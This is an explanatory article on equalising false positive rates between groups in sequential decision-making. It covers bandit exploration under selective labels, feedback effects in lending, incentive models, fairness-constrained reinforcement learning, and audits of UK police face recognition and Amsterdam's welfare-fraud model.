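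Mixtures matter because the most accurate rule may be unfair to one group and the next most accurate unfair to the other. Suppose one rule is wrong 20% of the time and its false positive rate is ten points higher in A than in B, while another is wrong 24% of the time and its rate is five points higher in B. Using the first rule for a random third of people and the second for the rest equalizes the rates, with an overall error of 22.7%. Bechavod and colleagues prove that no mixture of three or more rules can do better than the best mixture of two. If each rule is a point on a chart of error against gap, the mixtures fill the polygon around the points. The best mixture within the tolerance lies on an edge of that polygon, so it combines at most two rules.

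The learner's regret, compared with the best mixture that satisfies a tolerance of γ, grows no faster than about √T. With high probability, the gap in every round is at most γ plus a term of order T^(−1/4). For a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms, this means 1,000 exploratory approvals, about 1,000 extra errors and a gap of up to three percentage points above the tolerance.

Three points is roughly the sampling error in a survey of 1,000 people. As with a survey, halving it takes four times as many people, and a learner that wants a smaller gap has to explore for longer:

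| Exploratory approvals out of a million decisions | Extra errors, roughly | Gap above the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 point |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.3 points |

A lender satisfied with the second row does not need the bandit algorithm. It can approve 10,000 people, pick the fairest accurate mixture and never change it. Bechavod and colleagues' bounds for this simple strategy are the same as those in the second row. The adaptive stage helps a lender who wants fewer extra errors.

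These figures are optimistic because they leave out the theorem's logarithm, which is needed because the learner must estimate the gap correctly for all its rules at once. With 1,000 rules, including the logarithm raises the exploratory approvals from 1,000 to about 3,700 and the guaranteed gap from three points to about 12, still without the constants. The theorem also assumes that neither group's share of the relevant people is negligible. If 1,000 approvals include 450 harmless people from A and only 50 from B, a rule whose true false positive rate is 20% in both groups will show a gap of about 12 points or more one time in 20 by chance.

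### Why the early errors are unavoidable

Bechavod and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Their proof uses two almost identical imaginary populations and a learner with four rules. One rule approves everybody and another refuses everybody, and each is wrong half the time. The other two, the first and second careful rules, are each wrong only about a quarter of the time. In one population, the second careful rule is perfectly fair and the first has a gap of four times the tolerance. In the other population, the reverse is true.

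Until the learner has identified which population it faces, it has to satisfy the constraint in both. It can follow each of the two careful rules at most a quarter of the time, because using the first more often would break the constraint in one population and using the second more often would break it in the other. So for about half of its decisions, the learner has to approve or refuse people regardless of their merits, which adds about 25 errors for every 100 such decisions.

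This lasts longer the harder the populations are to tell apart. They differ by an amount proportional to the tolerance γ, so detecting the difference takes a number of observations proportional to 1/γ². That is about 1,000 people for a tolerance of three percentage points and 10,000 for a tolerance of one.

The argument also holds when the learner sees every outcome, because it counts everyone who arrives, whether or not the learner sees their outcomes. The unavoidable errors therefore come from having to guarantee fairness before anyone has measured it. Selective labels determine which kind of error the learner should make, because refusing everybody would be equally fair, but the learner would learn nothing.

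The proof establishes how fast the number of extra errors must grow, but its constants are too small to give useful numbers. With a tolerance of three percentage points, the proven minimum is less than one extra error in a million decisions.

### Who pays for the information

The exploratory phase treats the two groups identically, but whom it harms depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Suppose 1,000 people arrive, half from each of the groups in the first example, so 300 are true cases and 700 are not. Without exploration, the system would flag 225 of the true cases and 140 of the others.

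If a flag means detention, the court explores by releasing everybody. This benefits the 140 harmless people but harms the victims of the other 225. If a flag means refusing a loan, the lender explores by approving everybody, which loses it money on the bad loans and leaves some borrowers with debts they cannot repay. If a flag means an investigation, the agency explores by investigating everybody, including 560 innocent people it would otherwise have left alone. The false positive rate is then 100% in both groups, which satisfies the constraint, but every innocent person suffers the harm that the constraint is supposed to distribute fairly.

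Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that exploration may have downsides that cannot be justified, or may even be illegal, in criminal justice, employment and essential financial services. Random decisions can give two similar people different results, which may breach European non-discrimination law if one can point to the other as having been treated better without good reason. Lee and colleagues add that people judge random procedures partly by how familiar the procedures are, so customers may object to a lottery that a regulator would allow.

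Their objection also applies to Bechavod and colleagues' later rounds, because a mixture of two rules is a lottery. In the example above, the decision about a person whom the two rules classify differently would still depend on a random draw after the learner had finished exploring.

A court could not justify releasing every defendant just to collect data on outcomes. Exploring is much easier to justify in some of the other settings that Bechavod and colleagues mention, such as small loans, short-term hiring and online advertising, where one bad decision does limited damage and the person chosen usually benefits. Even in those settings, the people who arrive first are treated differently from those who arrive later.

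Lee and colleagues, building on work by Kilbertus and colleagues, suggest a compromise. The lender approves the clearly good applicants, refuses the clearly bad ones and experiments only on those in between. This costs less, but it gives up Bechavod and colleagues' guarantee. Some of the people the lender always refuses may be creditworthy, and they count towards the false positive rate, but the lender learns nothing about them. If one group has more of them, the estimated gap between the groups' false positive rates will be wrong, and experimenting in the middle band will not reveal the error.

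Valdrighi and colleagues cite a proposal by Lakkaraju and co-authors to use differences between human decision-makers to learn about some unseen outcomes without deliberate experiments. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another 60%, the lenient judge's records show how some of the people whom the strict judge detains would have behaved. The comparison is valid only if both judges receive similar cases, and it can't show how people whom even the most lenient judge detains would have behaved.

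### Exploring throughout in simulated lending

Valdrighi and colleagues let a lender explore all the time instead of in a separate phase. Their algorithm, SELLF, penalizes observed gaps that exceed half the tolerance, and it also penalizes refusing people who are very unlike those it has approved. The second penalty leads it to approve some risky applicants, which keeps its predictions about refused people reliable.

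They tested it in a simulated credit market based on real American credit scores. Applicants' scores rose one step when they repaid a loan and fell one step when they defaulted, so the lender's decisions changed the population. They measured fairness by the gap between two groups in the share of creditworthy applicants approved, and allowed a gap of up to five percentage points. If a flag means refusal, this gap is the same size as the gap in false positive rates.

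| Method | True gap | Lender's reward (from a start of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores fairness | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three fairness methods that measure the gap among approved people | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| A fairness method that can see every true outcome | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |
| SELLF, but refusing anyone it would approve with a probability below 25% | 5 points | 1,326 |

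The three fairness methods in the second row did little or nothing to reduce the gap because the gap they measured was always zero. SELLF met the tolerance without data on the refused applicants' outcomes. It also earned more than the method that had all the outcomes, so that method did not make the best possible use of full information. But the lender's gain was about 60% smaller with SELLF than with the method that ignored fairness. In the last row, refusing hopeless applicants outright raised the reward and still kept the gap at about five points, which is encouraging for lenders who cannot defend giving them loans.

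Valdrighi and colleagues ran two more simulations with other fairness measures, but those results do not carry over to false positive rates. One used COMPAS data and compared how often the court's decisions were correct for each race. SELLF had a gap of five points, while the methods without access to the hidden outcomes had gaps of six to 13. The method with the 13-point gap ended every run with exactly its starting reward, which suggests that it detained everybody, in which case its false positive rates would have been equal at 100%. The other simulation was about places on a course preparing pupils for a Brazilian school exam, and no method brought the gap in pass rates within the tolerance.

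### Groups about which less is known

A lender that has refused most applicants from one group has few repayment records for it, so its predictions about that group are less certain. If it prefers applicants it feels sure about, it will keep refusing that group and never collect the missing records. Lee and colleagues argue that applicants should not be disadvantaged by a lender's ignorance, particularly when past exclusion caused it.

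One suggestion from Lee and colleagues is to compare the lender's threshold with the upper end of the range of plausible estimates. Suppose the threshold is a 75% chance of repayment, and two applicants each have an estimated chance of 70%, with a margin of error of three points for the first and 12 for the second. The upper ends are 73% and 82%, so only the second gets a loan. As records accumulate, the margin shrinks and the advantage disappears by itself. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from affirmative action because the adjustment depends on uncertainty, not group membership.

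The rule should lower the false positive rate in the less familiar group, since it refuses fewer of that group's creditworthy members. But it does not ensure that the groups' rates are equal, and it could push this group's rate below the other's. It could also increase defaults in the group it is meant to help.

The experiments by Lee and colleagues offer little support for exploration itself. They simulated ten quarters of lending, with all outcomes known in the first quarter, and compared several ways of choosing whom to experiment on. When they made the recorded outcomes increasingly biased, these methods performed similarly. The only method that clearly improved both fairness and profit trained the model to account for the estimated value of the loans it refused as well as those it made, without experimenting on anyone. The results for false positive rates were too noisy to show a pattern.

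### Outcomes that arrive late

Even when an outcome becomes visible, it may take months or years. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an organisation that has several finished models and wants to find the best one while using them. A hospital, for example, might have three models that predict which patients will return within 30 days. For each case, the algorithm picks one model, sees its prediction and later learns the true outcome.

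An organisation can update its estimate of demographic parity as soon as a model makes a prediction, but for equalised odds it has to wait for the true label. The same must hold for equal false positive rates. The experiments by Kher and colleagues measured only demographic parity. Over 50,000 rounds, with labels delayed by up to 1,000 rounds on average, regret rose by at most 0.05 points, all of it from slower learning about accuracy. A system that had to equalise false positive rates would also learn about fairness more slowly.

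Small groups make this worse. In Kher and colleagues' bound, the regret from learning about fairness is proportional to one divided by the square root of the smallest group's share, so it is about 2.2 times as large when that group makes up 10% of the population as when it makes up 50%. For criteria that depend on outcomes, the frequency of the outcome also matters. For false positive rates, the relevant quantity would be the number of non-cases in the smaller group.

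Kher and colleagues expect, but do not fully prove, that learning will be slowest for the group with the worst combination of small size and long delays. Suppose group A makes up 80% of arrivals and 90% of its outcomes are known within a year. Then members of A with known outcomes make up 72% of all arrivals after a year. If group B makes up the other 20% and half of its outcomes are known by then, the figure for B is 10%.

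They assume that every label arrives eventually, whatever the decision, while Bechavod and colleagues assume that the visible ones arrive at once. In bail and lending, some labels never arrive and the rest arrive late, which is much harder to handle than either problem alone. A court that decides 10,000 cases a year and counts new crimes over two years could release its 1,000 exploratory defendants in about five weeks, but another 20,000 people would come before it by the time it knew all of those defendants' outcomes. Until then, it could be sure a rule was fair only if the rule ignored the facts of the case, such as releasing everybody. If it went back to its old rule while it waited, it would lose the guarantee of fairness for all 20,000.

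The court could not safely use the early results either. A new crime may come to light within weeks, while a defendant counts as harmless only after two years without one. The first recorded outcomes would therefore be mostly those of defendants who committed new crimes, and the harmless defendants needed to calculate a false positive rate would appear in the records last.

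## When people's behaviour responds to the decisions

A court's decisions may change how future defendants behave before the court learns how the ones it released behaved. A likely conviction can deter people from offending, and a refused loan can stop someone from building a credit record. A creditworthy applicant whom a bank refuses may leave the applicant pool for good. Each response changes a group's base rate or the mix of people in it, so the decision-maker has to equalise false positive rates in a different population the next time.

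### Two rounds of lending

Suppose a lender judges 1,000 people from each of groups A and B every year. A flag is a refused loan, so a true case is someone who would default, and a false positive is a creditworthy person whom the lender refuses. Applications come in three grades, which depend only on whether the person would repay:

| Application | People who would default | Creditworthy people |
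|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 10% |
| Middling | 30% | 30% |
| Strong | 10% | 60% |

At first, 40% of A and 20% of B would default. Middling applications are equally common among people who would default and people who would not, so a middling applicant's risk of default equals the group's overall default rate. A default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns, so the lender profits only from people whose risk is below one in three. It therefore refuses weak and middling applications in A but only weak ones in B, which gives false positive rates of 40% in A and 10% in B. The cheapest way to equalise them is to approve middling applications in A too, which lowers A's rate to 10%.

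The effect on the following year depends on how people respond to getting or being refused a loan. Suppose first that loans help. Among creditworthy people, 90% of those who get a loan are still creditworthy a year later, compared with 70% of those who don't. Among people who would have defaulted, 40% become creditworthy with a loan, compared with 20% without one. Now suppose that approval makes people complacent and refusal spurs them to improve, so the figures in each pair are swapped.

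| | Default rate in A | Default rate in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Second year, loans help, no constraint | 42% | 24% | 18 points |
| Second year, loans help, equal false positive rates | 36% | 24% | 12 points |
| Second year, complacency, no constraint | 38% | 36% | 2 points |
| Second year, complacency, equal false positive rates | 44% | 36% | 8 points |

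If loans make people complacent, the constraint makes group A worse off in the second year, even though the lender met it exactly in the first.

The steps the lender must take to meet the constraint have also changed. If loans help, the lender would still rather refuse A's middling applications in the second year, but approving them loses less money than in the first. By the fourth year A's default rate is 32%, and the lender would approve them even without the constraint. If loans make people complacent, both default rates are above one in three by the second year. The lender then refuses middling applications from everyone, and the false positive rates are equal at 40%, four times the first year's rate.

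The false positive rate can be misleading when people stop applying. Suppose the lender approved A's middling applications in the first year, and the 60 creditworthy people in A whom it still refused never applied again. If nothing else changed, A's false positive rate would fall to zero, because everyone the lender had wrongly refused would have stopped applying.

### Constraints that help or backfire

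Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied one round of a similar loop, in which a borrower's credit score rises after a repayment and falls after a default. They tested demographic parity and equal opportunity, the latter of which is the same as equal false positive rates if refusal is the flag. They proved that either criterion can raise or lower the disadvantaged group's average score. In the example above, the 300 extra loans in A lead to 180 repayments and 120 defaults. If a repayment raises a score by one step and a default lowers it by two, the group loses 60 steps overall.

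In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues simulated this kind of lending over many rounds, enforcing equal opportunity in each. The disadvantaged group received more loans than it would have from a lender that only maximised profit, but its credit scores fell further behind. Whether it was better off depends on whether loans or scores matter more. Approval rates for creditworthy people were equal in every round but unequal when pooled over the whole simulation, which can happen with any rate when groups change at different speeds.

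Zhang, Tu and colleagues, in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, follow the loop until it settles. Their update rule is the one used in the lending example:

next share qualified = (share qualified now × chance of staying qualified) + (share unqualified now × chance of becoming qualified).

Both chances depend on how many people the decision-maker accepts. Zhang and colleagues say acceptance has a "leg-up" effect when it helps people and a "lack of motivation" effect when it makes them complacent. They too tested demographic parity and equal opportunity.

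The same constraint can have opposite effects in their model. When applications are equally informative in both groups but one group can afford more tuition after a rejection, the effect of imposing demographic parity or equal opportunity depends on how people respond to decisions. Either constraint narrows the long-run gap in qualification, or at least does not widen it, if the leg-up effect dominates, but widens the gap or leaves it unchanged if complacency dominates. The two constraints can differ when the groups respond identically to decisions but unqualified people in one group tend to get lower test scores. In that case, if the leg-up effect dominates and qualified people are valuable enough to the decision-maker, equal opportunity always narrows the gap, while demographic parity may reverse it. If two groups would have ended up equally qualified without a constraint but their features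 are distributed differently, imposing either constraint makes them unequally qualified.

These theorems assume that the loop has only one resting point, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people's chances of staying or becoming qualified are extremely hard to measure. Their experiments used real credit scores and COMPAS records but made up how people respond to the decisions. In the COMPAS simulations, which had no fairness constraint, the reoffending rate sometimes never settled. When detention reduced later offending, the rate oscillated in 29% of the 125 settings they tried. This can happen because a high rate leads the court to detain more people, which lowers the rate, so the court detains fewer people and the rate rises again. Whichever effect dominates, anything that raises people's chances of becoming or staying qualified, such as training for new borrowers, raises the long-run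 share of people who are qualified.

### When equal error rates minimise crime

The best case for equal error rates comes from a model in which people choose whether to offend. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, assume that someone commits a crime if

gain from the crime ÷ penalty ≥ TPR − FPR,

where the gain is measured against the person's best lawful alternative. The true positive rate is an offender's risk of punishment and the false positive rate is an innocent person's, so only the difference between them deters. Groups may differ in what their members stand to gain, for example because one has worse access to legal jobs.

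Suppose strong evidence turns up against 60% of offenders and 10% of innocent people, and middling evidence against another 30% of offenders and 20% of innocent people. If the court convicts only on strong evidence, offending raises a person's chance of conviction by 50 percentage points (60 − 10). If it also convicts on middling evidence, offending raises that chance by 60 points (90 − 30). If it convicts everybody, offending doesn't change the chance of conviction, so there is no deterrence. The second rule deters most, however much people stand to gain from crime, so a court that wants as little crime as possible should use it for both groups. The false positive rate is then 30% in each group and the false negative rate is 10%.

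A common threshold on risk, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues favour, would do worse here. If 40% of A and 20% of B offend, a person with middling evidence against them has a 50% chance of being guilty in A and a 27% chance in B. A court that convicts everyone whose chance of being guilty is above 40% would convict on middling evidence only in A. The difference in B would fall from 60 points to 50, and more people in B would offend. A group's base rate helps the court guess who is guilty, but a person cannot change it by obeying the law, so relying on it weakens the incentive to obey. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they treat the amount of crime as fixed.

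The result depends heavily on the court's goal. Jung and colleagues aim only to minimise crime, so wrongful convictions matter only because they weaken deterrence. Their rule convicts whenever the evidence is more likely to come from an offender than from an innocent person, which in the example means convicting 30% of innocent people. A court that also wanted to avoid wrongful convictions would have to weigh them against deterrence. The best balance would depend on how many people in each group were close to offending, so the best false positive rates would usually differ between groups.

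The evidence must also be equally informative about both groups. If it were perfect for A and noisy for B, the best rule would make no errors in A and some in B. Jung and colleagues prove that, for several common families of distributions, including the normal, equal false positive rates lead to more crime than the best rule if the evidence separates offenders from innocent people better in one group than in the other.

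Their third assumption is that the court sees evidence about both groups equally often. When police decide whom to inspect, the best rule still equalises error rates among the people inspected. But innocent people in the group that police inspect more often have a higher overall risk of conviction.

Jung and colleagues suggest using the result as a diagnostic. If people respond to incentives and the error rates are unequal, then either the rule is not minimising crime or the groups differ in how often police inspect them or how good the evidence is. Those differences are undesirable in themselves, and Jung and colleagues would look into them before constraining the final decision. An auditor can also compare error rates without identifying the people at the threshold. Infra-marginality is a problem for other tests because they require the auditor to identify those people.

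According to *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023), if both groups have the same preferences, a rule that gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group before being judged must have equal error rates. This partly answers Long, whose student Filbert had no reason to want to be in the other section of the course. Filbert had already written his paper, whereas Patty and Penn consider people who do not yet know what evidence their behaviour will produce.

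### Different penalties for the same flag

Even under Jung and colleagues' rule, precision differs between groups if their crime rates differ. Equal base rates are one of the exceptions to the impossibility theorems, and Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, show how an institution could make them equal. They call the favourable decision "positive", so their terms are reversed here. First, the institution adds some randomness to its decisions so that both groups have the same false positive and true positive rates. Then it adjusts the consequences of a flag for each group until both groups break the rules equally often, which makes precision equal too.

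The second step works because people comply when

cost of complying ≤ penalty × (TPR − FPR).

In one of Penn and Patty's examples, compliance costs follow a bell curve in each group, with the same spread but a mean one unit higher in the disadvantaged group, here called A. Some people have negative costs and would comply without any penalty. If the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate 20% in both groups, the results are as follows:

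| Penalty for a flag (A, B) | Share who break the rules (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| none, none | 84%, 50% | 95%, 79% |
| 1.8, 1.8 | 50%, 16% | 79%, 41% |
| 1.8, none | 50%, 50% | 79%, 79% |
| 3.6, 1.8 | 16%, 16% | 41%, 41% |

The third row corresponds to Penn and Patty's own solution, which raises compliance in A from 16% to 50%. Precision is equal only when A faces the heavier penalty. False positives therefore harm innocent people in A more than those in B, even though the two groups' false positive rates are equal. If the institution rewarded compliance instead, A would receive the larger reward, which is easier to defend. Penn and Patty point out that means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income already attach different consequences to the same decision.

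Equalising compliance requires unequal penalties if compliance costs more throughout one group, as it does here. In another of Penn and Patty's examples, costs are more spread out in one group than in the other, and a single penalty brings compliance to 84% in both. In a third, the only set of consequences that equalises behaviour when applied to both groups punishes compliance, which falls from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both. Penn and Patty present their method as proof of what is possible and do not recommend it for any particular use. It applies only to conduct that people can still change, such as paying tax, not to a defendant's past record.

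Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, keep the consequences equal and vary the decision rule instead. In their model, an employer wants to hire productive workers from two groups, one of which starts with lower skills or finds training more expensive. If the employer uses a cut-off on a single test that is equally accurate for both groups, equal error rates require the same cut-off for everyone. Both groups then have the same incentive to train, and the disadvantaged group stays behind.

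An employer who measures several skills has more room to adjust. It can change the weights on trainable skills in each group until both groups are equally productive, then adjust the weights on fixed skills to equalise the error rates. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this is possible if there are enough skills of each kind. They describe the outcome as reform without unequal treatment, but two applicants with identical interview results can have different chances of being hired because of their group. The employer would have to defend these different hiring criteria, much as Penn and Patty's institution would have to defend different penalties. It also has to know how workers will respond before it sets the weights. In the simulation by Somerstep and colleagues, the gaps were close to zero for the workers used to fit the rule but did not disappear for new ones.

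### The constraint in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding the results of its actions, usually in a model called a Markov decision process. The process has a state, a set of possible actions, a reward for each action and a probability of moving from each state to every other. For the lender in the first example, the state is the two groups' default rates, the action is choosing which applications to refuse in each group, and the reward is profit. The requirement of equal false positive rates can limit the actions allowed in each round, limit the average gap between the groups' rates over the whole run, or serve as a second reward that the program balances against the first.

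Planning ahead can change which rule the lender prefers. Suppose that loans help and that each repaid loan earns one unit of profit. In A, the lender makes 220 units in the first year if it approves middling applications and 280 if it refuses them. The figures are 288 and 264 in the second year, and 329 and 254 in the third. Over the three years, the lender earns more under the rule with equal false positive rates, so a lender that cares enough about future profit would choose that rule without a constraint. A program that maximises each year's profit separately would keep refusing middling applications, because A's default rate would rise towards 45% and those applications would remain unprofitable.

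Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, treat fairness as an extra reward. For equal false positive rates it is

−|FPR of group A − FPR of group B|,

calculated over a sliding window of recent decisions, so the best possible score is zero. They tested the method in two simulations, each with ten runs of 500,000 steps. In one, a program built a team of 100 employees from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. In the other, it decided which credit card transactions from two continents needed an extra identity check.

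Only the fraud simulation tested equal false positive rates where a false positive is a mistaken burden. In the hiring simulation, Cimpean and colleagues used "predictive equality" to mean that unqualified men and women are equally likely to be hired. They also optimised predictive equality only in runs that ignored performance. When they balanced performance against group fairness, they used demographic parity or equal opportunity, so the study does not measure how much performance is lost by equalising false positive rates.

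The hiring program came close to satisfying all the group criteria even when trained only to build a good team, which suggests this was an easy test. Fraud detection was harder, and its results varied more between runs. Group fairness in fraud detection improved with longer windows, which Cimpean and colleagues attribute to the program having more time to correct earlier unfairness. They report fraud in about 10% of transactions overall but in 44% and 73% of those from the two busiest continents, and these rates are hard to reconcile.

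*Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making* (Du, 2025) used demographic parity. The method tries a grid of cut-offs and records the average reward and the average gap in acceptance rates for each. It mostly chooses the most promising cut-off whose gap appears within the tolerance, even after adding a margin for error. Du tested it on an artificial population and on two real datasets, with men and women as the groups. In all three, accepting more people from a group changed the scores of those who applied later. The table gives the average gap at the end of ten runs.

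| Data | Tolerance | No constraint | Adjustable penalty | Du's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 6 points | 9.5 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| German credit | 2 points | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS | 3 points | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Du's method also earned the highest reward, 0.76 on the COMPAS data compared with 0.14 for the learner without a constraint. The unconstrained learner could have chosen the same cut-off, so its low reward means that it searched badly, not that fairness improved performance. The constraint was also easy to satisfy, because the best fixed cut-offs that Du found accepted between 98.5% and 99.6% of people. With so few rejections, there is little room for a gap in acceptance rates, or in false positive rates if most people are not true cases.

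## Equal false positive rates in deployed systems

British police forces and the city of Amsterdam both tested their own systems and found that the systems wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The police kept using their system while the government bought a replacement. Amsterdam corrected its system, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it.

### Police face recognition

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Software made by Cognitec scores how similar each photograph is to the picture and returns those that score above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results of a test of this software.

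The test used pictures of 401 volunteers, mainly actors and police cadets, and about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database also held a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match was a mistake. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one match.

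| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False matches, white men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.4% |
| False matches, white women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| False matches, Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| False matches, Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| False matches, Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| False matches, Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Volunteers correctly found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

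At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. The rate also differed greatly between Black women and Black men.

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false matches, and the software still found 97.4% of the volunteers who were in the database. At 0.9, every group's false positive rate was zero, and therefore equal, but the software found fewer people. The share of searches for Black men that found the right person fell from 98.9% to 83.0%, while for Asian men it fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%.

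The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that the setting police use finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's figures, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps are large. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The laboratory's figures suggest that many of the lost suspects would have been false matches. But the laboratory used mostly sharp pictures, and a stricter threshold probably loses more genuine matches in blurred frames from security cameras.

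### A rate per search and a rate per person

In these searches, the innocent person at risk is somebody in the database, not the person in the picture. The laboratory's rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of searches, whereas the usual false positive rate divides by the number of innocent people who could have been flagged. An innocent person's risk also depends on how often the police search for people who look like them.

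The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if the people in the pictures had the same ethnic and sex balance as people under arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, the results for two of the groups were as follows:

| | Black women | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that return a false match | 72% | 8% |
| Share of all searches | 1% | 69% |
| Share of false top matches | 9% | 29% |
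| False top matches for each photograph, per million searches | 0.4 | 1.3 |

All four rows concern searches for people who are not in the database. The last row can be calculated from the other three because the test database held about 30,000 photographs of each group. A search for a Black woman is far more likely to return a false match, but an innocent white man in the database is about three times as likely as an innocent Black woman to be the top false match, because the police search for white men much more often. At a threshold of 0.8, this second comparison probably reverses, since false matches for white men almost disappear. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people the police search for can matter more than the bias of the software.

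The false positive rate per search also depends on the size of the database, and the real database is about 100 times as large as the test database. If 1% of its photographs show Black women, a search would compare a Black woman's picture with 190,000 photographs of Black women, up from 30,000 in the test. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of a false match at a threshold of 0.8 would rise from 9.9% to nearly 50%.

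The false positive rate for live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watch list, has yet another denominator. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that ten of the London Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false. That is about 0.5% of alerts, but the false positive rate was 0.0003% because its denominator includes about three million scans of passers-by. Neither figure is broken down by group, and ten false alerts are too few for a reliable comparison between groups.

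### What inspectors and ministers did about it

Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a parliamentary record. The government later asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how police use facial recognition searches and whether the bias had affected anyone. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a face-recognition vendor's account of the inspectorate's November 2026 report, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match.

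The government had defended the system mainly by saying that trained officers check every match and look for other evidence before they act. The inspectors found that this did not always happen. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and a few relied on matches so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also confirmed that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

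CaraComp adds that the police did not always record their searches. Without complete records, no one can calculate a false positive rate for the whole process. An auditor would need to know, for each group, which matches officers rejected, which they pursued and which of the people they pursued turned out to be innocent.

Also in November 2026, the government published its response to a consultation on police use of the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statutory framework and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a Home Office announcement from the same day, says the government will make clear that any technology used by law enforcement must pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. It does not specify which error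 rates testers should compare or set a maximum gap between groups.

The Home Office also describes a new algorithm, which forces can adopt from 2027, as "without bias". The earlier *Summary* made a narrower claim, that the new algorithm has settings with no statistically significant demographic variation in performance, meaning no variation too large to put down to chance. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, but almost any system would pass if the test were small enough. For the old software at a threshold of 0.85, the difference between the false positive rates of 1.2% for Black women and 0% for white women was not significant.

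### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those above a threshold for investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. The news organisation Lighthouse Reports investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) is their main article, and *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports) describes their methods.

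The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had claimed benefits before. It did not use nationality, gender or age. The journalists obtained counts of its correct and mistaken flags, from which they calculated several measures of fairness. For the city's first model, three of these were:

| Measure | Wrongly flagged people as a share of | Dutch | Not Dutch |
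|---|---|---|---|
| False positive share | everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This share is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group who are not true cases, so equalising it does not equalise false positive rates when that proportion differs between groups. In these data the proportion was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. If the city had brought both shares to 13.7%, the false positive rates would still have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for the others. An applicant who had done nothing wrong would have been about 1.3 times as likely to face an investigation if they were not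 Dutch.

The two measures are closer when true cases are rare, as they were among ordinary applicants. The false positive share also has a practical advantage, because a city can calculate it by investigating only the people it flags.

Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women. The city also examined its human caseworkers, who tended instead to wrongly flag more women and more Dutch nationals.

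To correct the model, the city changed how much each past investigation counted in training. Among justified investigations, it gave more weight to those of people with Western nationalities and less to those of people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for unjustified investigations. This weakened the link in the data between nationality and being worth investigating, so the model was less likely to learn to penalise traits more common among migrants.

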